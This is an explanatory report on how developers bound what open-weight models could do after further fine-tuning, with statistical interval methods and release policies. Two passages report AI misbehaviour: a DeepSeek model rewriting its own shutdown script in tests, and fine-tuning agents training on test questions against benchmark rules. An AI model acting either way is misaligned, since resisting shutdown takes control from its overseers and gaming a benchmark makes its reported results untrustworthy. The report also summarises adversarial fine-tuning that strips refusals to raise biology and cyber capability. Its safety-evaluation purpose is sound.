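# Stating conservative bounds on fine-tuned capability when a model's weights are released

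## What is a developer predicting when it releases a model's weights?

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which together turn input text into an output. Developers produce the weights in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights as the model processes billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands or more specialised chips, and it produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to use it. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, finds that capability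 improvements come increasingly from work done after pretraining.

A developer can host a model, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people use it through an app or a programming interface. Alternatively, it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them, which is called an open-weight release. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss were released this way. Open weights let small groups study and adapt a model they could not afford to train, speakers of minority languages tune it to their needs, and hospitals run it without sending patient data to anyone else.

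A developer that releases a model's weights is predicting, whether or not it writes the prediction down, what the model will be able to do after other people train it further. Tests before release show only what the model can do with its training so far, and the difference can be extreme. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten public base models alongside their later fine-tuned versions. One of its tests was SWE-bench Verified, which requires a model to repair real software faults by working through a code repository step by step. Base models score near zero on it even with many tries, because they cannot reliably issue well-formed commands to the tools. Yet they may already have much of the skill. In the two model families compared in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), several parts of the working routine were present before fine-tuning,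 and the fine-tuned versions mostly carried them out more reliably. A near-zero score at release is therefore weak evidence about scores after further training.

### Why nobody can take the forecast back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then returned to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not roll back in the same way.

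Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can keep it or post it elsewhere, even after a platform such as Hugging Face takes the model down. Bengio and colleagues think that removal still stops many casual misusers. A developer can repair a hosted model for every user at once, but repaired weights reach only the people who choose to install them. The developer also cannot see what people do with the released model, so it may not learn that its forecast was wrong. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe release as one-directional in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this irreversibility as the reason work done before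 release matters so much.

### Five things to fix before the question has an answer

"How capable could this model become?" has no answer as it stands. Someone has to fix the test, the actor's budget, the recipes allowed, the period, and the statistic. (A recipe here means one full way of fine-tuning and running a model: data, training method, compute, tools and inference settings.)

An experiment by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, shows how much the outcome depends on these choices. They gave AI agents, meaning language models that write and run code on their own, a base model, a target test, one high-end chip and ten hours. The agents had to find data and choose methods themselves. The experiment covered 28 combinations of four small base models and seven tests. Each base model's starting weights stayed the same, so the differences in outcome come from everything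 else.

How much fine-tuning improves a model's score depends on the test. The best agent in that study, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score on BFCL, which checks whether a model calls software functions correctly, from 1.5% to 75.9%. In the same amount of time, it raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, only from 1.7% to 5.0%. A single statement about "capability after ten hours of fine-tuning" would be badly wrong about one of these tests.

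A budget should include skill as well as compute and data, though skill is easy to forget because it has no unit. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same four base models and the same ten hours, but improved the agent that does the fine-tuning. The agent, a model with 35 billion parameters, first scored 13.08 on the benchmark's overall scale. After training on recorded sessions of successful fine-tuning work, it scored 29.95. A budget stated only in chip-hours would not have captured this difference in skill.

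Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run whatever they can find; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer. A professional team can publish its modified version, and an ordinary user can then download it. The budget that matters is therefore that of the strongest party willing to share the result, which a survey of most downloaders' budgets would miss.

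The list of allowed recipes has to include ways of running the model as well as ways of training it. Rank and colleagues measured an overall score of 7.5 for base models without further training when they were given only the questions in a chat format. The same models, with unchanged weights, scored 18.1 when they saw a few worked examples first, without the chat format. The benchmark's rules also forbade agents to train on the test questions or submit somebody else's fine-tuned model, and some agents did both anyway. Excluding training on the test questions seems right for a release forecast too, because such training raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Excluding distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, would be hard to defend because distillation has made fine-tuning much cheaper and nobody polices it after release.

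The period matters because the set of allowed recipes grows as people invent new ones, so a five-year forecast covers more recipes than a one-year forecast. The last part to specify is the statistic, which needs some notation.

### The predicted quantity

Write Y(m, r, t) for the score on the named test when someone applies recipe r to model m at time t. Time has its own place because a recipe may draw on public data and tools that improve while its wording stays the same. Let R(B, t) be the set of recipes that an actor with budget B could carry out at time t. If the release happens at t₀ and the period has length T, the best attainable score is

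$$Y^*(m; B, T) = \max\{\,Y(m, r, t) : r \in R(B, t),\; t_0 \le t \le t_0 + T\,\}.$$

A longer period or a larger budget only adds candidates to the set, so it can raise Y* but never lower it. A bound worked out for a small budget therefore doesn't cover a large one. No one ever observes Y* itself. A developer that tries forty recipes learns the best result of those forty, which is a lower bound on Y* (measurement luck aside) and can be well below it.

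The median fine-tune is far easier to estimate but mostly irrelevant, since harm would come from the unusually good attempts. High quantiles lie between the median and the maximum. The 0.98 quantile, for example, is the value that 98% of scores do not exceed. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate this quantile as a function of pretraining compute and call the resulting curve a capability boundary. They avoid the maximum because their data contain outliers in every model family, and a curve through the maximum would follow those outliers.

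Coverage is the share of outcomes that in fact fall within the stated bounds. Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer issues 50 upper bounds, each meant to hold with probability 0.98, and that later results stay below 45 of them. Coverage is 90%, and the bounds were too low. (Whether a bound should cover the next single outcome or a stated share of all outcomes is a separate choice, with its own types of interval.)

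A high quantile can mislead because the more people try to beat it, the likelier it is that somebody will. If 100 independent attempts each have a 2% chance of exceeding the 0.98 quantile, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The number 100 is only an illustration, and real attempts are not independent because people copy one another, but a popular model attracts far more than 100 attempts.

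A quantile also depends on which attempts are counted, so anyone who states one has to name the population. Suppose 10 of 100 serious attempts score above 60%, which puts the 0.98 quantile of that group above 60%. If we add 900 hobby projects that all score lower, only 1% of the enlarged pool exceeds 60%, and the quantile drops below it even though the serious attempts have not changed.

### Four sources of error

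Test scores are imprecise partly because tests have a limited number of questions. AIME 2025 has 30, so each is worth 3.33 points. If a model would answer half of such questions correctly in the long run, its score on any one set of 30 has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.6 points. Picking the best result makes this problem worse. For example, if forty recipes all have a true success rate of 50% and make their errors independently, the highest-scoring one will get about 21 of 30 right on average and look like a 70% recipe.

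Recipes differ, and so do repeated runs of nominally the same attempt. When Rank and colleagues ran the agent GPT-5.2 three times, its average on BFCL was 52.5% with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, so they could predict almost nothing about one run from another. The software around an agent also mattered. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 overall with OpenAI's command-line program and 7.7 with an open-source alternative.

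Model families, meaning models from one developer that share architecture, data and training method, respond differently to training. On BFCL, Rank and colleagues report 84% for the official fine-tune of SmolLM3-3B and 67% for that of Google's Gemma-3-4B. Part of that gap comes from the recipe, since Hugging Face had trained SmolLM3-3B specifically for tool use. The results of Gao and colleagues are evidence against each family having a fixed handicap that one could estimate once and then subtract. With GPT-5.4 as the trainer, SmolLM3-3B scored lowest of the four base models, at 23.11, and Qwen3-4B scored highest. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the trainer, SmolLM3-3B scored highest, at 40.69. Family and recipe interact, so an estimate of either one's effect depends on the other.

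Agents have also reached higher scores over time with the same four base models in PostTrainBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, got 9.9 overall, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 23.2 by March 2026. In November 2026, Gao and colleagues reported 36.36 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They used a later version of the benchmark, with training data downloaded in advance and more guidance for the agent, so part of the last increase comes from the change in conditions. But an outsider working on published weights would benefit from the same improvements. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that the boundary at a given level of compute stayed roughly the same from one period to the next for four of their six tests, while it kept rising in mathematics.

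It helps to separate these errors because reducing one does little to reduce the others. A longer test reduces only the noise from having a finite number of questions. Trying more recipes narrows the uncertainty about known methods, and data from more model families narrows the uncertainty about a new family. Methods that do not exist yet cannot be measured on release day, so the developer can only look at how far earlier forecasts fell short.

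### Why the two kinds of mistake cost different amounts

If the forecast is too low, a developer may publish a model that somebody later trains past a dangerous threshold, and the copies stay in circulation. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), people may not notice that a model has crossed such a threshold until after it has been released and misused. If the forecast is too high, the developer withholds a model that would have been safe. Researchers and small firms then go without the weights, but the developer can still release them later.

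A developer can choose which quantile to forecast by comparing the losses from forecasting too low and too high. Suppose each point by which the forecast falls short causes a loss of a, and each point by which it overshoots causes a loss of b. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by a per point if the true score lies above it and increases the loss by b per point if the score lies below. The two effects balance where the probability of a score at or below the forecast equals a/(a + b). If falling short is 49 times as bad as overshooting, the best forecast is the 0.98 quantile. Zhang and colleagues build a slightly smoothed form of this asymmetry into their curve-fitting, but they chose the level to trace the upper edge of observed scores, not from an estimate of harm. A developer would have to argue for its own ratio. Linear losses are also a crude assumption, since one point across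 a danger threshold may matter more than ten points below it.

A cautious bound is useful only if it is also as low as the evidence allows, and people disagree about how low that is. A bound of 100% on every test has perfect coverage, but it would rule out every release.

### A bound on a score is not a verdict on harm

Even a correct bound on Y* describes only performance on a test. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which pre-deployment test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. A test can also understate how useful a system is to a would-be attacker if it leaves out the one skill the attacker lacks.

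Tse and colleagues say four things determine harm: the capability someone can extract from the weights, the setting in which people deploy the model, the actors who might misuse it, and the resilience of the surrounding society. Resilience depends, for instance, on whether DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. The same capability can be tolerable in one society but not in another.

Many assessments look instead at marginal risk, which is what a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, relies on such a comparison with OpenAI's hosted model o3. But the baseline changes with every release, and Bengio and colleagues warn that increments that each look acceptable can add up to a large increase in total risk. A later result could refute a bound such as "no fine-tune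 within this budget will pass 60% on this test before 2029" (the numbers are again illustrative). Biologists, security specialists and governments would have to judge whether a model that scores 60% is dangerous, because fine-tuning data can't settle that question.

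## What do developers state at release today, and what do release policies require?

OpenAI made an unusually direct attempt to estimate fine-tuned capability when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of other open-weight models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which describes only the version they ship. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined outsider might, and compared the result with models already in use. The findings contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights.

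### The adversary OpenAI had in mind

The researchers assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, strong reinforcement-learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised training data, and a seven-figure compute budget in US dollars, but who could not train a model of gpt-oss's quality from scratch. This adversary falls somewhere between a professional team and a well-resourced actor on the scale that Tse and colleagues use. To simulate it, the researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software and the company's most effective techniques. Few outsiders could have matched that in 2025, so the choice of trainer was cautious.

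They fixed the budget and the tests but didn't say how long they meant the results to hold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, tracks a third area, AI self-improvement. The researchers left it out because they thought capability there was not close to the policy's "High" level and that modest further training was unlikely to raise it much. They made this forecast of fine-tuned capability without an experiment.

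They expected no dramatic gains in general ability from the biology and cybersecurity training either. They reasoned that because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of data, more training would bring improvements in particular areas. This is plausible, and it fits the results of Rank and colleagues, who measured huge improvements starting from base models, which had no such training. But the argument covers only more of the same kind of training, so it gives little reason to rule out dramatic general gains from a method that did not exist in 2025.

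### What the fine-tuned model could do

In biology, OpenAI used four tests of its own. They cover practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down, the ability to find faults in experimental procedures, and longer written answers. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3, OpenAI's hosted model, on the test of practical knowledge and below it on the other three. It did not reach the experts' level at finding faults in procedures. (On one such test OpenAI sets that level at 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.)

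A model's score at release can be a poor measure of what it can do after fine-tuning. On the test with written answers, the released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the approximate expert level of 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from the model no longer refusing and from its using a web browser.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks from new technology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. The fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

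The fine-tuned gpt-oss was usually the strongest open-weight model, though often by a small margin. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528 on one of the fault-finding tests. On the written answers, the researchers could not distinguish its performance from that of R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking. On a new test built from 52 unpublished laboratory procedures, it led the other open models by a statistically significant margin, but gpt-oss led them even without the fine-tuning. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already public, without significantly advancing the frontier.

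Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are security puzzles from competitions, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. The trained model scored slightly higher on that test, but still within the confidence interval of the original model's score. On every cybersecurity test, o3 matched or beat all versions of gpt-oss. In five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

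The researchers then tried other approaches, including supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They also fitted a curve to the effect of repeated attempts and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional set. They thought a well-resourced actor working offline might manage that many, but that the number would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system. The same weights can therefore have very different scores depending on how many attempts the recipe allows, so a bound that doesn't specify the number is not very informative.

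Most of the failures the researchers saw had nothing to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools, made little use of hints or gave up on promising approaches too early. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in general agent skills, so the researchers were not surprised that training on security puzzles added little. This is a risk for a forecast that has to hold for several years, because if general agent skills are the bottleneck, a better way of training them could raise the security score without anyone working on security.

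### What the 95% intervals cover

OpenAI reported 95% confidence intervals for its scores, but these are not limits on what fine-tuning could achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the intervals were calculated for cybersecurity, where a challenge counts as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. The researchers drew a new set of attempts at random from those recorded for each challenge, allowing repeats, and recomputed the score. They did this many times and reported the 5th and 95th percentiles of the recomputed scores.

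One problem is the label on OpenAI's intervals, which run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the recomputed scores and so are 90% intervals by the usual convention. The upper end, which a release decision depends on, is a 95% limit on its own. But a reader who compares these intervals with another developer's ordinary 95% intervals will think OpenAI's measurements are more precise than they are.

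The scope of the intervals matters more. Redrawing the attempts estimates how much the score might have varied if the same trained model had tried the same challenges again. It doesn't account for chance in which challenges are in the test, chance in the training run, or any recipe the researchers did not use. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 40%, with an interval from 36% to 44%, and another team with better data later reaches 52%. The second result would not contradict the interval, which covers only repeated attempts by the first model on the same challenges.

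The procedure also breaks down when every recorded attempt at a challenge failed. Every redrawn set then contains only failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. But a model that succeeds on 22% of independent attempts will still fail twelve times in a row about once in twenty, so zero successes in twelve attempts is weaker evidence than the zero-width interval suggests.

The biology scores also come with 95% intervals from resampling ("bootstrapping"), but resampling one fine-tuned model's answers can't show how a differently trained model would have answered.

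The additional cybersecurity experiments are better evidence about recipes because they varied the recipe, and the four-point ceiling is informative. But one team tried only a handful of variations on one kind of puzzle and kept the results separate from the intervals. The team also lists reasons it may have fallen short of the model's maximum: its training data was small and had gaps, its tools were basic, and further pretraining might add knowledge that fine-tuning cannot. It doesn't estimate how many points fixing any of these could add, and a developer would need that estimate to turn a measured score into a bound.

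### Why the comparison with o3 gives no distance

OpenAI's case for release depended heavily on a comparison with o3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was less capable than o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. If both claims are correct, gpt-oss is below "High" too.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests and one point higher on one internal test. The gap between o3 and "High" can't be measured in points, because OpenAI defines that level by the help a model gives, not by a test score. The gap may not have been large in biology, since OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent, from July 2025, as "High" in that area. A ten-point gain from a better fine-tuning recipe might or might not have brought gpt-oss to "High", and the study gives no way to tell which.

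The researchers acknowledge a different weakness in the comparison with open-weight models. They did not fine-tune R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking in the same way as gpt-oss, so they underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities. As a partial substitute, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a product that appears to use R1 with browsing. The uneven fine-tuning probably makes the comparison overstate what the gpt-oss release adds. If an untuned model beats the fine-tuned gpt-oss, it is more capable. But the comparison does not measure how much gpt-oss would add if all the models were fine-tuned in the same way, and a difference "within noise" does not prove that the models are equally capable.

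As a release statement, the study provides scores and a coverage level that accounts for one small source of error. It gives no bound on capability under fine-tuning recipes outside the experiment, and no method for computing one.

### Inkling and the missing numbers

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. The company explains the decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It ran internal tests for dangerous knowledge, general misuse and harmful images and audio, and gave four outside organisations early access. Among these, FAR.AI looked for dangerous cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

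The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its dangerous-capability tests on them. These versions "did not provide new uplift", meaning extra help to someone trying to cause harm, and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that release was not likely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. It published no scores or intervals with this conclusion, so readers cannot tell how far below a dangerous level either model was, or how large a difference the tests could have detected.

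The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but its description fits a narrower experiment than OpenAI's. Training a model to comply shows what it can already do, but not what it could do after training in biology or security, which OpenAI tried to measure. How much this matters seems to depend on the area. OpenAI found that removing refusals accounted for a good part of the improvement in biology, and that specialised security training added almost nothing. A developer could use those results to defend the narrower test, but it would be assuming that Inkling responds to training as gpt-oss does. The results of Gao and colleagues on four small models are a reason to doubt that kind of assumption.

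Thinking Machines says it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next, how uncertainty should affect that decision, what changes in capability should stop the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. It promises a more detailed framework with access criteria and stop conditions.

Their proposal for staged access could help answer the question about uncertainty. Before publishing weights, a company can let customers fine-tune the model on the company's own servers, as Thinking Machines does with a service called Tinker. The company can monitor use and withdraw access, so this stage is reversible. It could also record the scores that outsiders reach with their own data and training loops, which would give it evidence about recipes its own staff had not thought of. This record would be far better than guessing, but it would be incomplete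 because customers who know the company is watching will not attempt everything an anonymous downloader would.

### Two distances that both go by the name of margin

Release policies often require a "safety margin", which is best kept separate from the allowance for forecast error. In an invented example, a developer forecasts a best fine-tuned score of 47 and adds 8 points in case the forecast is too low, so it states a bound of 55. If experts place the danger threshold at 60, the safety margin is the 5 points between the bound and the threshold.

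A developer that subtracts its forecast, instead of a conservative bound, from the threshold can report a safety margin of 13 points, but ordinary forecast error could reduce that margin by 8 points. If a policy requires a safety margin but doesn't specify whether to measure it from the forecast or the bound, both 13 and 5 points would be acceptable for the same model.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

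On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which stated for the first time when it would not publish a model's weights. A day later the file was gone from the company's website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The terms survive in press accounts and in copies that readers saved. Guancha gives no reason for the removal, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) presents the policy as current. It is therefore unclear whether the rules will bind DeepSeek at its next release.

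Under the policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with others in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. A model gets a separate tier in each area, since a model that is average overall may lead in one of them. L1 means the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that area, and DeepSeek may publish it after the standard assessment. L2 means it matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is still below the frontier, which DeepSeek represents with a set of leading hosted models.

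For L2, DeepSeek analyses how close the model comes to "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, taken from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also applies mitigations, preferring those that still work after release, and considers releasing the model in phases. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the business newspaper Yicai, that the company's ethics committee of at least seven members must approve publication.

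L3 covers models that reach or exceed the frontier. DeepSeek may publish the weights of such a model only if the analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has recorded that margin internally. DeepSeek sets no minimum size for this margin. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing the full analysis of the margin. The press accounts mention neither a coverage level nor a method for calculating the margin. The most detailed account, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), ends with the question of how anyone will quantify it.

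A more promising requirement in the same account is that DeepSeek's assessors record, for each harm, the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and what the release contributes both on its own and cumulatively. An assessor could give an upper prediction bound under "uncertainty", but writing "moderate" there would also meet the requirement.

DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without the filters it runs on its own servers, because those filters aren't released with the weights. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI had recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. None of the four press accounts mentions a test after further training, though. Without one, DeepSeek would be measuring the capability that the forecast starts from, but not how much further training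 adds.

This matters most for L1, which requires no margin. A new model could score just below today's strongest open-weight model before fine-tuning and well above it afterward. DeepSeek could reply that people can fine-tune the stronger model too, so the new one adds little. That argument is reasonable if both models gain about as much from fine-tuning, but it fails if the new model responds unusually well to some training recipe. Comparing the models before fine-tuning would not show this.

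### Lower thresholds for open weights

In the November 2026 framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should assess an open-weight model by the capability that a well-resourced outsider could extract from it. They consider testing the model under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before release. They also argue that a developer should consider the whole distribution of later variants instead of one finished system.

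They conclude from this that an open-weight model, judged by what it can do on the day of release, should count as too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted model would. The lower threshold allows partly for later training and partly for the loss of control, since more people can use the weights in more settings, and the developer can no longer monitor those users or cut off their access.

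A developer should make a separate reduction for each of these reasons. With the invented threshold of 60, if the developer allows 20 points for fine-tuning gains, including the error in forecasting them, the released model may score at most 40. If it also decides that a score of 55 with open access is as dangerous as 60 behind a monitored service, the limit falls to 35. If it then tests a version that it has already fine-tuned, it should still start from 55, but subtract only an allowance for recipes better than its own, because the score already includes the gains from its own recipe. A single reduction "because the weights are open" would hide how much was subtracted for each reason. Tse and colleagues give no figure for either reduction.

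Tse and colleagues also think that the threshold could rise over time, because defenders can use open weights too and a wide community may find threats that a single company would miss. The net effect depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers' capabilities. Here the framework relies on an overall judgement of the model, its users, its setting and society's resilience, which they explicitly prefer to a separate test for each.

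They write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, but they are wrong to add that simulated tampering, which includes fine-tuning, provides "tighter upper bounds". A fine-tuning experiment also gives a lower bound, though usually one closer to the worst case, since somebody else may find a better recipe. Its result becomes an upper bound only with an added argument about the recipes nobody tried. A developer that took "upper bounds" literally would publish its own best result as the most the model could do.

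The framework is clearer about uncertainty than the other release policies. Safety training is often the only protection that still applies once the weights are out, and outsiders can undo it. Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled interface. They want developers to account for this added uncertainty when they report an estimate and when they use it later. They don't say whether developers should express it as an interval, a range of scenarios or a sentence, and they don't set a coverage level.

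The framework's decision rule has three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, provided that the risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and its potential modifications, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. This in effect requires a bound on the best attainable score, but not a probability that the bound holds. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access, and in the red zone it suspends release. The example of staging is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners and became public only after the safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI co-wrote the framework and is citing its own conduct as good practice, but the example does show that a commercial company can delay public release until it has finished its safety evaluations.

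A developer might also try to limit the capability that fine-tuning can reach by removing hazardous material before pretraining. Tse and colleagues regard this as one of the most durable defences, since a user cannot reactivate something the model never learned. OpenAI roughly halved several kinds of biology data for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as OpenAI's hosted model o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Halving is much milder than removal, so the two findings need not conflict. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it while the model is running, so a bound for such a model has to cover recipes that give it search tools and documents.

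### Google DeepMind's buffer and the EU's margin

Google DeepMind had used a similar idea since the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks, and designs its tests to give a warning before a model reaches one. The gap between the warning and the critical level is the "safety buffer". In 2024 the company aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

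These numbers set the time between tests, and the buffer has to be large enough to cover the progress a model makes in that time. The company did not state the buffer's size in test points or the probability that it would be large enough. In the 2025 version, it added that it might test more often or move the warning level if progress suggested that the buffer was no longer adequate. This is sensible for a hosted model, because the company can act on the next test result. After an open-weight release, the next test may reveal a problem that nobody can act on. A buffer designed for three months of fine-tuning progress would then have to cover all the progress that outsiders make for as long as the weights are in use.

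The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most useful list of what a safety margin should allow for. Developers can follow the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, including those with open weights. A developer that signs the chapter must define measurable risk tiers or other suitable criteria and include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

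The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and account for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessment itself, and the effectiveness of safeguards, which people may circumvent or switch off. The Code's example for the sources of risk is a capability that improves after the assessment, a description that fits fine-tuning after release well. Its examples for the assessment are tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

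The reference to historical accuracy sets the Code apart because it ties the margin to something a developer can measure. If a developer's earlier forecasts were usually too low, it has a reason to add more to the next one. But the Code gives no number, coverage level or formula for doing so. Suppose a developer's last five forecasts fell short by six points on average. It could cite that record and add either two points or twenty to its next forecast, and a regulator could not tell from the Code's wording on the margin which was right. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template safety policy that draws mainly on this chapter, and warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

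## Which kind of statistical interval fits a release claim?

None of these policies specifies a kind of interval, so a developer that wants to state a bound has to choose one, and the choice can move the bound by more than 20 points. Suppose a developer fine-tunes its model ten times before release, and the ten scores average 40 with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the average) of 5. The developer could honestly publish a 95% upper bound of 42.9, 49.6, 54.6 or 65.1, depending on what it means the bound to cover.

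All four calculations treat the scores as independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose true mean and standard deviation the developer doesn't know. Here x̄ is the average of the n scores, s is their standard deviation, and t(q) is the q-quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Student's t has heavier tails than the normal distribution, which allows for the error in estimating a standard deviation from a few scores.

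### Four bounds from the same ten scores

A confidence bound on the average limits the mean score of all fine-tunes of this kind:

$$\bar{x} + t(0.95)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 40 + 1.833 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 42.9.$$

If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, 95% of the bounds it calculated would lie above the true mean. But if the true mean and standard deviation equalled the estimates, about 28% of individual fine-tunes would score above the bound of 42.9. More data would increase that share, because the bound would move closer to the mean. After a thousand fine-tunes, the bound would be about 40.3, and nearly half of later results would exceed it.

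An upper prediction bound limits the score of one new fine-tune:

$$\bar{x} + t(0.95)\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}} \approx 49.6.$$

The 1 under the root accounts for the spread of the new score itself, and the 1/n for the error in the estimated average. *Prediction Limits*, a software manual from NIST, the US standards institute, gives a more general formula for the average of m new scores, in which 1/m replaces the 1. With m = 1 it gives the prediction bound, and as m grows it approaches the confidence bound on the mean. According to ASTM Standardization News (2011), the magazine of an industrial standards body, the new observation has to come from the same population, under the same conditions, as the old ones. The prediction bound therefore doesn't cover an outsider who uses a better recipe.

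A tolerance bound has two percentages, because it lies above a stated share P of all fine-tunes with a stated confidence. Young (2017), in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*, gives the formula as

$$\bar{x} + k s, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\; t_{n-1;\,0.95}\!\left(\sqrt{n}\, z_P\right),$$

where z_P is the P-quantile of the standard bell curve and t now refers to the noncentral t distribution, a shifted and skewed relative of Student's. For ten scores and 95% for both percentages, k is 2.911 and the bound is 54.6. It is higher than the prediction bound because the prediction bound's 5% failure rate is an average over lucky and unlucky samples. A developer whose ten scores happen to lie close together will get a prediction bound that more than 5% of fine-tunes exceed. The tolerance bound has to cover its share in 95% of samples, including most of the unlucky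 ones.

The last bound is a joint one for the best of K future fine-tunes. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among the K attempts:

$$\bar{x} + t\!\left(1 - \frac{0.05}{K}\right) s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}.$$

For K = 100, the t value rises from 1.833 to 4.781 and the bound is 65.1, which is slightly too cautious. The correction adds the 100 chances of failure as if no two attempts could exceed the bound together, but when the ten original scores are misleadingly low, many attempts will exceed it. An exact method, which R Documentation's *predIntNorm* credits to Dunnett in 1955, gives a bound between 62 and 63.

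| Bound | What should stay below it | From 10 scores | From 20 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The average fine-tune | 42.9 | 41.9 |
| Prediction | The next fine-tune | 49.6 | 48.9 |
| Tolerance | 95% of all fine-tunes | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Joint (Bonferroni) | The best of 100 more | 65.1 | 59.9 |

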